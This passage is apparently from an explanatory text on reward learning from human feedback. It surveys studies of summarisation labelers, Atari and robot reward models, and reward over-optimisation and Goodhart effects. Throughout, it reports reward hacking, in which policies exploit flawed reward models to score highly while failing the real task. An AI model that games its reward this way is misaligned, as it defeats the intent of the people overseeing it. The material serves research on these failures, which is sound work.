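Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The researchers told labelers to reject summaries with information that wasn't in the text, but didn't mention copying. The original model occasionally copied a sentence, and those summaries were accurate, so labelers picked them and training made copying more common. The models that paraphrased often did it badly, swapping people's names or merging two sentences into a false one. On this account, the labelers followed their instructions, and the resulting model at least doesn't make things up.

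That doesn't explain why labelers also rejected the human summaries, which the researchers considered accurate and better at conveying the overall message. The second explanation is that labelers wanted to work fast and used copying as a shortcut. They could check in seconds whether a sentence appeared in the article, but had to read the article to judge whether a paraphrase was fair. OpenAI's announcement describes the rule as "if the summary copies, then select it".

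Both explanations could be true, and the preference results alone can't separate them, because the summaries that copied most were also the most accurate. Either way, the reward model and the policy worked as intended. The policy learned to produce what the labelers chose, and asking the same labelers to judge the results could only confirm that. Ziegler and colleagues warn about this. They checked the models during the project by judging outputs themselves, but felt uneasy about publishing figures from those checks, and the accuracy counts are the only such figures they report.

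### Running people and training at the same time

The team blames the online set-up for much of the trouble with data quality. A schedule set how many answers the system needed at each point in training, with 75% of those added during training due by the halfway point. If the labelers fell behind, the policy's training paused. The system retrained the reward model 19 times during training.

A bug in data collection, reward learning or policy training broke the whole run, and the researchers could often find it only by switching to offline data and testing each part separately. Labelers typically had to return their answers within about half an hour, which left little time for checks. By the time Scale AI identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have been trained on that person's answers. The test questions showed text from the original model, so they became easier to distinguish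 from real questions as the policy changed during a run.

Ambiguity made all this worse, since a careless labeler is hard to pick out when honest ones often disagree.

One failure came from a bug in the code, not from the labelers. While reorganising the code, the team accidentally reversed the sign of the reward in a sentiment run. Normally this would have produced incoherent text, and the failure would have been obvious at once. But the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the policy stayed close to natural language while it looked for the lowest-rated continuations. Because the instructions told labelers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, the model learned to write only that, however innocent the starting passage.

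The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem when training had finished. The labelers would have been well placed to notice it earlier. The researchers suggest giving every labeler a way to stop a run, like the cord that workers on a Toyota assembly line can pull. A reward model that can identify the best outputs can also identify the worst, and here the sign of the reward determined which of the two the policy was trained to produce.

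For later work, the team planned to collect answers in batches. Labelers judge a large set of outputs, the researchers fit the reward model, freeze it and train the policy on it, and labelers then judge the new policy's outputs. This gives the researchers time to check every batch and lets them debug one part of the system without running the others. Batches remain a common compromise. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) uses them for DPO, a method that trains a policy directly on comparisons without a separate reward model, because fully online collection is still expensive. Batching does have a drawback, since studies cited in *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) suggest that online learning often produces better results than offline learning.

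### A second attempt at summaries

A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tried again in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, this time collecting human comparisons in batches. Ziegler was one of the main authors. They trained only on Reddit posts, showed labellers two summaries instead of four, and published a dataset of 64,832 comparisons. Their models had 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. They first trained each policy to imitate human summaries, so that it started as a passable summariser, and measured the KL penalty from that initial model.

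The researchers put most of their effort into the labelers. They paid labelers by the hour rather than by the comparison, which removed one reason to rush. New labelers went through paid training on shared examples, and for some of these they saw which summary the researchers had picked and why. Before comparing two summaries, labelers wrote down their interpretation of each without having seen the post, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading it. Labelers could ask questions in a shared chat room, and researchers sometimes discussed disagreements with them by video call. The researchers dropped the labelers who performed worst.

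Labelers agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, while researchers agreed with each other on 73%. In 2019, the Reddit figures had been 38% and 61%. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because a random choice matches half the time with two options and a quarter of the time with four. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement, labelers went from 17 to 54 in their agreement with researchers, while the researchers' agreement with each other hardly moved, from 48 to 46. So the task was about as ambiguous as before, but the labelers now applied the researchers' standard. (The 2020 figures leave out comparisons where somebody had no preference, which raises them a little.)

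The 77% comes from one set of summaries. Across all the training data, the researchers estimate 73%. Taking the majority of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77% where they could test it, but they mostly collected one answer per comparison to cover more summaries. Removing the labelers who agreed least with the researchers didn't improve the reward model, and labels that people gave with low confidence were still better than no labels.

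### What improved

Labelers preferred the smaller feedback-trained model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model about ten times as large trained only by imitation. The larger feedback-trained model did better still, partly because it wrote longer summaries. After a correction for length, it beat the human summaries about 65% of the time, roughly five points less than before. Length accounts for about a third of the gap between this model and an imitation model of the same size.

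Labelers also graded the summaries from 1 to 7 for accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. The larger model did better than the imitation models on all four, most clearly on coverage. It received the top overall grade 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the human summaries. It also wrote good summaries of news articles without any training on news, almost matching a model of the same size that was trained on news.

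ROUGE would have been a poor guide to these improvements. It agreed with labelers on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from the imitation models, but on only about 50%, no better than chance, when both summaries came from a feedback-trained model. The larger reward model still agreed with labelers 62% of the time. But policies trained on an earlier version of this reward model wrote worse summaries when the KL penalty was too small.

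### Whether copying persisted

Stiennon and colleagues measured copying as the share of neighbouring word pairs in a summary that also occur in the same order in the source. On Reddit posts, training the imitation models on human feedback lowered this share from 49% to 46% for the larger model and raised it from 49% to 53% for the smaller one. The 2019 figures count whole sentences, so the exact fall in copying is unknown, but human feedback no longer made summarisers copy wholesale.

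The labelers' choices also showed a mild preference for copying. Picking whichever summary copied more would have matched their answers 58% of the time on summaries from the smaller imitation model, and 53% on summaries from the larger feedback-trained one. It would have matched the researchers' own choices 62% of the time, so this preference is not a sign of carelessness. The reward model had learned to do more than detect copied text. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time, although both versions use almost the same words.

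No experiment changed only the labelling, so this doesn't prove that better labelling removed the copying. The 2019 model that started from imitation had also copied few Reddit sentences, about 6%, so the new starting point might explain much of the change. But the 2019 labelers preferred the copying model to that one 80% of the time. If the 2020 labelers had shared this preference, training would probably have pushed the policy towards copying again.

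The later study also makes the 2019 labelers look better in one respect, because the new labelers also preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human summary. The researchers examined 143 of these comparisons and found 20 in which labelers strongly preferred the copied sentences. In 13 of the 20, the human summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article. The human summaries come from the highlights that news sites print beside a story, for readers who have already seen the headline. The copied sentences were also 50% longer, but labelers still slightly preferred them after the researchers corrected for length.

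Labelers in 2019 preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to the human summary 97% of the time, but those in 2020 rated the same kind of copying poorly. This is partly because in 2020 Stiennon and colleagues removed human summaries shorter than 24 tokens, many of which were poor. The 2019 data still included one that reads "Emma music gud yes very love magic", and a labeler who preferred three sentences from the post was probably right.

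The improvements required thousands of hours of work from labelers, and training the larger policy took the equivalent of about 320 days on a single graphics processor. The code was also hard to get right. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), an open reproduction of the Reddit experiments, lists more than 20 implementation details and explains that such details can significantly affect the stability of training. Stiennon and colleagues also lacked the resources to test whether labelers would have been more useful spending the same hours writing good summaries for a model to imitate.

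## Reward models that fit their data and fail on new behaviour

When an agent trained on human judgements behaves badly, the reward model isn't always at fault. Ibarz and colleagues considered four possible causes in their Atari experiments:

1. The reward model doesn't fit the answers.
2. The agent fails to find behaviour that the reward model scores highly.
3. Some of the answers are mistakes.
4. The person giving the answers wants something other than a high game score.

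A synthetic oracle's answers always match the game score, without error. If an agent trained on them does badly, the cause should be a poorly fitted reward model or poor optimisation.

To check the fit, the researchers let a trained agent play and totalled the true reward and the reward from its final reward model over stretches of 25 steps and of 1,000 steps (about a minute of play). They then plotted one total against the other. A perfect reward model would put every point on a straight line. With synthetic answers, most games came reasonably close, especially over the longer stretches, so the researchers ruled out a poor fit as the main problem.

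Reward models fitted to human answers didn't match the true reward in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In the earlier tests with simulated mistakes, human error rates seriously hurt results only in Montezuma's Revenge, so mistakes probably don't explain the mismatch in Breakout and Pong. In those two games, the annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, so it was sometimes worth dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotator also punished deaths, which don't reduce the game score, and the agent became passive.

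These plots cover only the agent that trained alongside the reward model, so they can't show how the reward model would score an agent that plays differently.

### Training a new agent on a finished reward model

Ibarz and colleagues tested this by freezing the reward model from the most successful run in each game and training a new agent on it from scratch. This should have been easier than the original task, since the reward model was fully trained from the start. But the new agent did not do significantly better than agents trained with online answers in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward kept rising while the game score collapsed.

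The researchers link these failures to timing. The learned reward matched the true reward less closely over short stretches, and in some games an agent can exploit a reward that comes at slightly the wrong moment. For example, if clips of the agent picking up a key also show the moments before, the reward model may give some reward for standing next to the key. An agent could then collect that reward indefinitely by never picking the key up.

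The 2017 experiments had produced a different failure in Pong. When Christiano and colleagues asked all their questions at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. An untrained agent misses most balls, so the early clips probably showed many lost points and very few won ones. People's answers could teach the reward model that losing a point is bad but gave it little evidence that winning one is good, and people were no longer answering questions by the time the agent could have won points.

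Both failures come from distribution shift, the difference between the behaviour a reward model was trained on and the behaviour it later has to score. Human answers constrain the reward only for behaviour similar to what people have judged. For anything else, the network extrapolates, and the reward it predicts can be too high or too low. Reinforcement learning then searches for behaviour with a high predicted reward, so it tends to find behaviour that the model overrates. This can happen even when the model is right about almost every ordinary clip.

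In online training, people keep judging clips while the agent learns, and their answers correct loopholes in the reward model. As the agent exploits a loophole more often, the behaviour appears in more of the clips, people mark those clips as worse, and the predicted reward falls. Ibarz and colleagues saw temporary drops in score during online training, particularly when the answers contained mistakes, but they found lasting exploitation only with frozen reward models. The correction isn't immediate, though, because their human annotators answered in batches about every six hours, and in that time the agent took about 1.2 million steps. That delay is harmless in a simulator, but a robot handling a real porcelain cup could break it before the next batch of answers arrives.

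### A fresh agent as a test of the reward

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) turned the frozen-reward experiment into a general test. Most earlier work had evaluated only the original agent, whose behaviour supplied the clips. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues also trained new agents on the frozen reward model and measured the true reward they earned.

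Their main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose true reward is based on forward speed minus a penalty for large motor forces. A program compared 2,000 pairs of 50-step clips, choosing the preferred clip at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities. The researchers varied how long the original agent trained between batches of comparisons, up to a total of 8 million training steps, but kept the number of comparisons the same. For each setting, they ran reward learning ten times and trained five new agents on each resulting reward model.

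Longer training improved the original agent but made the fresh agents worse, probably because an agent with more training time soon runs well, so most of the clips show good running. In the 8-million-step run that the researchers examined, the clips mostly had high true rewards, while those from a 1-million-step run covered the whole range. A fresh agent starts out flailing, and the reward model was trained on few clips that show how flailing turns into running. The researchers offer this as a hypothesis and did not test it by directly changing the mix of clips. If they are right, distribution shift can come from behaviour worse than that in the training data, as well as from tricks that the original agent never discovered.

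The effect didn't appear in a 10-by-10 grid where the agent had to reach one corner. Fresh agents did about equally well no matter how long the original agent had trained. The researchers suggest that on such a small grid the original agent either finds the best policy for its reward or fails to explore at all, which leaves little room for a gradual decline.

In a larger grid, a wall with a narrow gap separated an inner half from an outer half, and the agent earned reward for staying inside. The original agents mostly stayed there, so few clips showed the outer half. When the reward model was a single network, some fresh agents did much better than the original agent, but almost as many earned close to nothing. The network had wrongly assigned high rewards to places in the outer half, and when one of these exceeded every reward inside, the best policy under the model was to go there.

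Averaging five networks solved the problem in this grid. Every fresh agent did at least as well as the original one, because the networks made different errors in the outer half and averaging reduced the largest errors. The original agents performed about the same with one network or five, so an experiment that measures only the original agent, like the 2017 test of the ensemble, may not show this benefit.

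Someone who only needs a policy for the original environment can keep the original agent and discard the reward model. McKinney and colleagues accept this, but argue that such a method has learned a policy rather than a reward. The difference matters when researchers want to train a larger network or switch to a better algorithm, and it matters even more for general-purpose robot reward models such as Robometer, because every policy trained on them is a new agent.

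### Features that accompany the goal

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used three simulated robot tasks to study how a reward model can fit its data well and still be wrong. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. In the second task, a robot arm has to bring a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in the third, it has to scratch an itch on a person's arm.

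To create training data, the researchers replaced between 0% and 100% of an expert policy's actions with random ones, which gave runs of varying quality. An oracle compared all pairs among 324 runs, 52,326 pairs in total. The researchers fitted a reward model to the oracle's judgements, trained a policy on it, and compared that policy with one trained on the true reward. The table gives averages over three runs.

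| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pairs the reward model ordered correctly | 97% | 98% | 93% |
| Learned reward of the policy trained on it | 45 | 277 | 17 |
| Learned reward of the policy trained on the true reward | 3 | 124 | 10 |
| Success rate of the policy trained on the learned reward | 10% | 60% | 1% |
| Success rate of the policy trained on the true reward | 83% | 99% | 97% |

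None of the four causes from the Atari study explains these results. The reward models predicted new answers well, and the oracle made no mistakes and had no goal of its own. The policies had also optimised the learned reward well, since they earned more of it than the policies that could do the task.

In the feeding task, the reward model failed because it used a signed distance where the true reward uses an absolute one. Let d be the spoon's position in centimetres relative to the mouth, negative in front of it and positive behind it. The true reward includes the term −|d|, which is highest at the mouth. Almost all the training runs approached from the front, where −|d| and d are equal, so a reward model that uses d ranks those runs correctly. But at 10 cm behind the mouth, −|d| is −10 and d is +10, so the model scores that position above the mouth, where d is 0. The trained robot tried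 to move the spoon past the person's face and behind their head.

The Reacher arm folded up and spun. In the training data, good runs had slightly higher joint speeds than bad ones, so the reward model learned to reward speed slightly. This hardly mattered at ordinary speeds, but the arm got more reward by spinning very fast than it could by touching the target. The same reward model correctly scored a folded arm below a successful reach when the arm wasn't spinning.

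A reward model can rely on features that accompany success without causing it. Tien and colleagues call this causal confusion, and *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls it reward confusion. A policy can make a similar mistake even when its reward is correct. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin is always at the right end during training, so agents can learn to run right instead of looking for the coin.

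### What made the confusion worse

Joint angles and speeds don't affect the true reward in Reacher, and removing such irrelevant inputs from the reward model drastically improved the policy. The policy did worse the more of these inputs remained. Removing irrelevant inputs didn't help in the feeding task, because the misleading feature there was the spoon's position, which the reward model needs.

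Missing inputs did even more damage. When the reward model for the feeding task had no information about the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. It succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the reward model had that information. (In the main experiment, a reward model with full information led to a success rate of only 60%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.) A policy without information about the food still succeeded 99% of the time when trained on the true reward, so the missing input was a problem only for learning the reward.

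Mistakes in the answers also made the policies worse, even though the reward models remained highly accurate. In one comparison, reward models that correctly predicted 99.5% of new answers produced worse policies than models that correctly predicted 98.5%. Larger reward models didn't reliably help either. EPIC measures the distance between two reward functions, ignoring differences in scale and potential shaping. By this measure, a larger network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the training runs (0.21 compared with 0.23), but further from it on the behaviour of the trained policies (0.71 compared with 0.60).

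None of these changes solved the itch-scratching task. A scratch requires the tool to touch the right spot, move far enough along the skin and not press too hard. The reward model received every measurement needed to detect a scratch, but never learned to combine them. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added an input indicating whether the robot had just scratched.

### How helpful answers trapped an agent

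People sometimes cause a similar problem by trying to help. Ibarz and colleagues expected people to do better than the oracle in games that are hard to explore, because a person can recognise a promising move long before it scores. The annotators did favour clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions, but their answers created what the researchers call reward pits, where the agent got stuck repeating behaviour that led nowhere.

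For example, an annotator might prefer clips in which the agent walks towards a door but have no strong opinion about clips in which it walks away. The reward model then learns to reward each approach without penalising each retreat, so the agent can get more reward by pacing back and forth than by going through the door. Potential-based shaping would subtract the reward for approaching whenever the agent retreated, but annotators judging two-second clips don't check that rewards and penalties balance in this way.

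Rewarding partial progress can help, as it did in Enduro in 2017. It probably also explains why human answers beat synthetic ones in BeamRider in the later study. In those games, repeating the same behaviour keeps earning points, but in Montezuma's Revenge the agent eventually has to stop approaching the door and do something else. Ibarz and colleagues found that demonstrations gave more consistent guidance there, since they show the whole route.

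### Whether more data is enough

The reward models may have needed more answers, or answers about the right behaviour. Tien and colleagues tested the first possibility by repeating their experiments with 780, 7,140 and 52,326 comparisons. Success in the feeding task rose from 6% to 44% and then 60%, but it rose only from 4% to 10% in Reacher and from 0% to 1% in itch scratching. When the answers contained mistakes, more comparisons seemed to make the policies worse, even though the share of wrong answers stayed just under 3%.

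More data did fix the reward model in HalfCheetah. With 780 comparisons, it scored a poor policy above the expert's policy, but with the larger datasets it scored the expert's policy about as high or higher. Policies trained on the reward model still did badly, which the researchers attribute to the learning algorithm. They think the reward model succeeded because the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the model's inputs.

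The evidence that asking about the right behaviour helps is mixed. Online answers closed the loopholes in Atari. Tien and colleagues tried a similar approach, adding comparisons with ten runs of the latest policy to their original dataset in each of 50 rounds. The reward models predicted the answers very well, but the policies remained poor. The researchers call this experiment preliminary, and its tasks and algorithms differ from those in the Atari study, so it doesn't overturn the earlier result, but it does show that online answers don't always work. Penalising the policy for leaving the training data didn't help either. A second network estimated how far the policy had moved from the data, and the policy apparently learned to exploit that network's errors too.

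Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, collect feedback on the behaviour that exploits a flawed reward. They train a policy on a flawed, hand-written reward and ask for comparisons between that policy's runs and those of a reference policy. A network uses these comparisons to learn a correction to add to the written reward. If the written reward ranks a pair wrongly, the training loss favours lowering the reward of the rejected run over raising that of the preferred one. In tests with synthetic comparisons on benchmarks that provoke reward hacking, this method matched or beat every alternative tested and needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

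Collecting more answers can't fix some failures. If the reward model can't detect spilled food, people's judgements about spills will look like noise or become associated with some other feature. If annotators reward hitting the ball in Pong, more answers will only make the reward model more accurate at rewarding hits.

### Wrong objects and false successes

Vision-language reward models are trained on far more data than the reward models in the Atari studies, but they show the same kinds of failure. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) trained a policy for a simulated nut-assembly task on scores from a vision-language model that had not been adapted to the task. The predicted reward rose throughout training, but the policy never succeeded. The model had often labelled the task a success before it was complete, and the policy learned to reach the states that were mislabelled.

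Models built for robots make similar mistakes. In one example from *RoboReward* (2026), Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave full marks to a robot that was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it above the towel. It also gave 2 out of 5 to a robot that had successfully opened a drawer. *Position* (2026) showed three leading robot reward models videos of real failures, and all three gave rising rewards while the robot was failing. The paper argues that reward models need recordings of real failures, because artificial ones made by altering successful runs don't resemble the way robots fail in use.

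*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) reports the most careful of these experiments. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was partly open. At the start, the policy succeeded 17% of the time and opened the wrong drawer 14% of the time. The researchers trained it on several rewards and measured the results from the simulator's own records. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with margins of error between about 3 and 5 points.

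| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| The simulator's measure of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | +5.9 | +11.6 |

All three rewards would have seemed to work judging by the success rate alone. Checking Robometer's overall accuracy in advance would not have revealed the problem either. Robometer scored a random success by the starting policy higher than a random failure 85% of the time, but this fell to 54%, close to chance, when the failure was a wrong drawer. Wrong drawers made up only about a sixth of the failures, so they had little effect on the overall figure.

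The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, from the previous section, explains why successes and wrong drawers both became more common. It multiplies the probability of each outcome by a factor that grows with its reward. Suppose successes and wrong drawers get the same score, high enough to make each 2.7 times as likely relative to the other failures, in which the robot mostly achieves nothing. Success then rises from 17% to 30%, wrong drawers rise from 14% to 25%, and the other failures fall from 69% to 45%. Wrong drawers become more common as long as they outscore the runs they replace, even if they don't outscore successes.

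Luo and colleagues used this rule to predict results on a second task, stacking a red cube on a block with a decoy cube nearby. They predicted that training on Robometer would make the robot stack the decoy more often in one specific arrangement of the cubes out of three. Decoy stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and didn't increase in the other two.

The researchers also ran the drawer policies on a real Franka arm, with 120 attempts for each reward. Training in simulation with Robometer as the reward raised the success rate from 11% to 18%, but also raised the rate of choosing the wrong drawer from 8% to 24%. Policies trained with the simulator's measure of completion succeeded in 20% of attempts and chose the wrong drawer in 10%.

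To repair the reward, the researchers redrew each recording so that every object not named in the instruction stayed in its starting position, then had Robometer score the altered images. A robot that opens the wrong drawer then appears to have moved nothing. Training on these scores raised the success rate in the simulator by 14.1 points and the wrong-drawer rate by only 1.9 points. On the real arm, the wrong-drawer rate was 11%. The method needs no extra human answers, but it does need a program that can redraw the scene, and it can't detect when a robot opens the right drawer and breaks it.

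## What happens as a policy optimises a learned reward harder

Robometer's overrating of the wrong drawers is one case of a general problem. An output can earn a high score because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Overrated outputs are therefore more common among the highest scorers than among outputs in general, even if the model's errors average to zero. A policy still usually improves at first, but if training continues, it may reach over-optimisation, where the learned reward keeps rising but the true reward falls.

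### Why selection favours errors

Best-of-n selection produces the effect without any training. The policy writes n outputs, the reward model scores them, and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the true quality of the outputs follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each score is the true quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula that covers this case. When both averages are zero, an output with score s has an expected true quality of

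s × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of error)

Here the variances are equal, so on average half of any score is error. The highest-scoring of 100 outputs has an average score of 3.55 but an average true quality of only 1.77. The reward model therefore overrates that output by 1.77 on average, although it doesn't overrate the average output.

In this example, true quality still rises with n, but only half as fast as the score. Gao and colleagues point out that errors like these can't make quality fall, so a fall must have another cause. A rare flaw in the reward model is enough to produce one. Suppose the reward model wrongly gives one output in 1,000 a score of 10, when that output's true quality is −3. The table adds this flaw to the example (all the numbers are invented).

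| Outputs to choose from | True quality without the flaw | Chance that a flawed output wins | Winning score with the flaw | True quality with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.0% | 2.25 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 9.5% | 4.16 | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 63.2% | 8.01 | −1.05 |

The winning score keeps rising down the table, while true quality rises at first and then falls below its starting value. Someone checking 100 random outputs would miss the flaw nine times out of ten.

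### The decline in human preference

Stiennon and colleagues saw the same rise and fall when human labelers judged summaries. They trained policies on an early version of their reward model with different KL penalties, so some policies moved much further from the starting model than others. Labelers compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labelers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its predictions were anti-correlated with labelers' preferences.

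The final reward models had at least one error that a policy could exploit, a bias toward longer summaries. When labelers edited a summary to improve it and made it shorter, the larger reward model scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. The researchers did not test whether length caused the decline.

Fixed formulas can be over-optimised too. When the researchers used best-of-n selection to maximise ROUGE, which counts words shared with a human summary, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with any of the learned reward models.

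### Measuring the curve with a stand-in for people

Mapping this curve precisely takes very many human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model instead of people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's earlier work on InstructGPT, a language model trained to follow instructions. It scored 100,000 pairs of responses, and the higher-scoring response in each pair was labelled as preferred. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model and tracked the gold model's scores for the policy's responses.

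They measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. With the starting policy's gold score set to zero, the results fitted two formulas:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes the early improvement, and β describes how quickly further optimisation reduces it. The researchers fitted both separately for each method. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and its prediction held when they tested it at n = 60,000.

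Suppose, with invented coefficients, that α = 1 and β = 0.1 for best-of-n. The gold score is 0.9 at d = 1 and 2.1 at d = 3. It peaks at 2.5 when d = α/(2β) = 5, then falls to 2.1 at d = 7 and zero at d = 10. The peak corresponds to a divergence of 25 nats. The divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching the peak would take about 200 billion outputs. Even the researchers' 60,000 outputs reach only 10 nats, or d = 3.2, so in this example best-of-n would not reach the decline in practice.

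Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further. Its curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), which is 10.3 for α = 1 and β = 0.3 and corresponds to a divergence of about 106 nats. The peak is very sensitive to β. Lowering β from 0.3 to 0.25 moves the peak to d = 20.1 and raises the best gold score from 3.1 to 5.0.

Reinforcement learning needs a larger divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to over-optimise. This is because best-of-n searches close to the starting policy, while reinforcement learning changes the policy further at every step, including in ways that don't affect the reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the small model's score instead of the divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

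### What moved the curve

In reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted reward models of every size, while β fell smoothly as size increased. Larger reward models therefore gave about the same early progress, but a higher peak and a later decline.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size predicted the gold model's choices hardly better than chance. Above that threshold, using four times as many comparisons substantially improved the result, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference.

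In a comparison of policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the larger policy did not over-optimise more. It started with better responses and gained less from training, but both policies peaked at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between the two scores. With only two sizes tested, this is weak evidence about much larger policies.

The same type of curve appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar methods. The reinforcement-learning formula had half the error of a quadratic curve when fitted to the share of responses that GPT-4 preferred to human-written ones. Correcting for response length changed the results but did not remove the over-optimisation.

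Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their curves measure only the gap between a small reward model and the gold-model labels it learned from. In practice, human labels can also differ from what people actually want, as when evaluators rewarded the gripper that only appeared to hold an object. The gold model and the small models also share an architecture and may make the same mistakes, in which case the gold score would not reflect some of the damage. None of the policies was capable enough to manipulate its reward model deliberately, so the researchers warn against extrapolating the curves to systems that are.

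### Why a low average error guarantees little

Testing a reward model on held-out comparisons can't rule out a bad result, because the test weights each error by how often the behaviour occurs in the test data, and the trained policy may behave quite differently.

Suppose a reward model is exactly right about every output except one. The ordinary outputs all have a true reward of 0, and the exception has a true reward of −5 but gets a score of 20. If the starting policy writes it once in a million outputs, the average error is 0.000025, and almost no test set will contain it. With a KL penalty of β = 1, the formula for the best policy multiplies the probability of this output by e²⁰, or about 485 million. After rescaling, the policy writes it 99.8% of the time, and the average true reward falls to almost −5. (This β is the size of the KL penalty, not the coefficient in the curves.)

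Guaranteeing how well the optimised policy performs requires a limit on the reward model's largest error. If the reward model is never wrong by more than ε on any output, the policy with the highest learned reward is at most 2ε worse than the best one, since the model can underrate the best policy by at most ε and overrate the chosen one by at most ε. The average error on a test set can't establish such a limit, but it is still useful. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same held-out loss were about equally robust to optimisation, whether they reached that loss through model size or through more data.

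### When a KL penalty fails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines when a KL penalty is enough to make up for an imperfect reward. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) In the paper, the learned reward is U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. Whether the penalty is enough depends on how often the starting policy produces extreme errors.

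A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential as x grows. A tail that shrinks like 1/x³ is heavy, and the tail of a normal distribution is light. The researchers prove that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, some policies earn an average reward as high as you like while staying as close as you like to the starting policy.

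One can construct such a policy by choosing a high threshold t and raising the probability that the reward exceeds t to 10/t. This adds about 10 or more to the average reward. The table shows the resulting divergence if the original probability was 1/t³ or e⁻ᵗ.

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | Divergence, heavy tail (1/t³) | Divergence, light tail (e⁻ᵗ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
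| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the heavy tail, the policy's divergence from the starting policy goes to zero as t grows, while with the light tail it stays at about 10 nats. In the heavy-tailed case, the policy behaves almost exactly like the starting one but very occasionally produces an output with an enormous reward. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average hardly changes because the policy has hardly moved, so all the extra reward is error.

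Kwa and colleagues also prove that loosening the KL penalty makes the true reward of the best policy grow without limit, provided that the error and the true reward are light-tailed and independent of each other, and that the true reward has no upper limit.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. In the researchers' example, the true reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model is exactly right about outputs whose true reward is below −1 or above 1, but its errors on the rest have a standard deviation of 2. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Yet because only mediocre outputs get noisy scores, the very highest scores go almost entirely to them, so selecting for ever higher scores brings the average true reward back to zero.

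To see which case applies in practice, the researchers examined two open reward models, Starling, which has 7 billion parameters, and a smaller one with 1.4 billion. Starling's rewards for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normally distributed, as did the smaller model's rewards for random strings of tokens. Starling's rewards for random strings were ambiguous. The researchers also searched directly for high-scoring strings. Using the best one in 1% of responses would require over 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03, so it would be a poor exploit. However, the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, and light-tailed rewards suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed.

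These open models therefore seem to be outside the worst case, but Gao and colleagues still observed over-optimisation. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in Gao's reward models depended on the true reward, so that outputs with large errors also tended to be bad. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked as well as it has.

The theorem about heavy tails proves that bad policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Still, it implies that a policy can be unsafe even when its divergence is small, so an occasional output with an extreme score is worth checking even if the averages seem fine. Limiting the reward to a fixed range rules out unlimited errors, but it can distort tasks where extremes matter. For example, a trading program would receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one if both fell below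 the range.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

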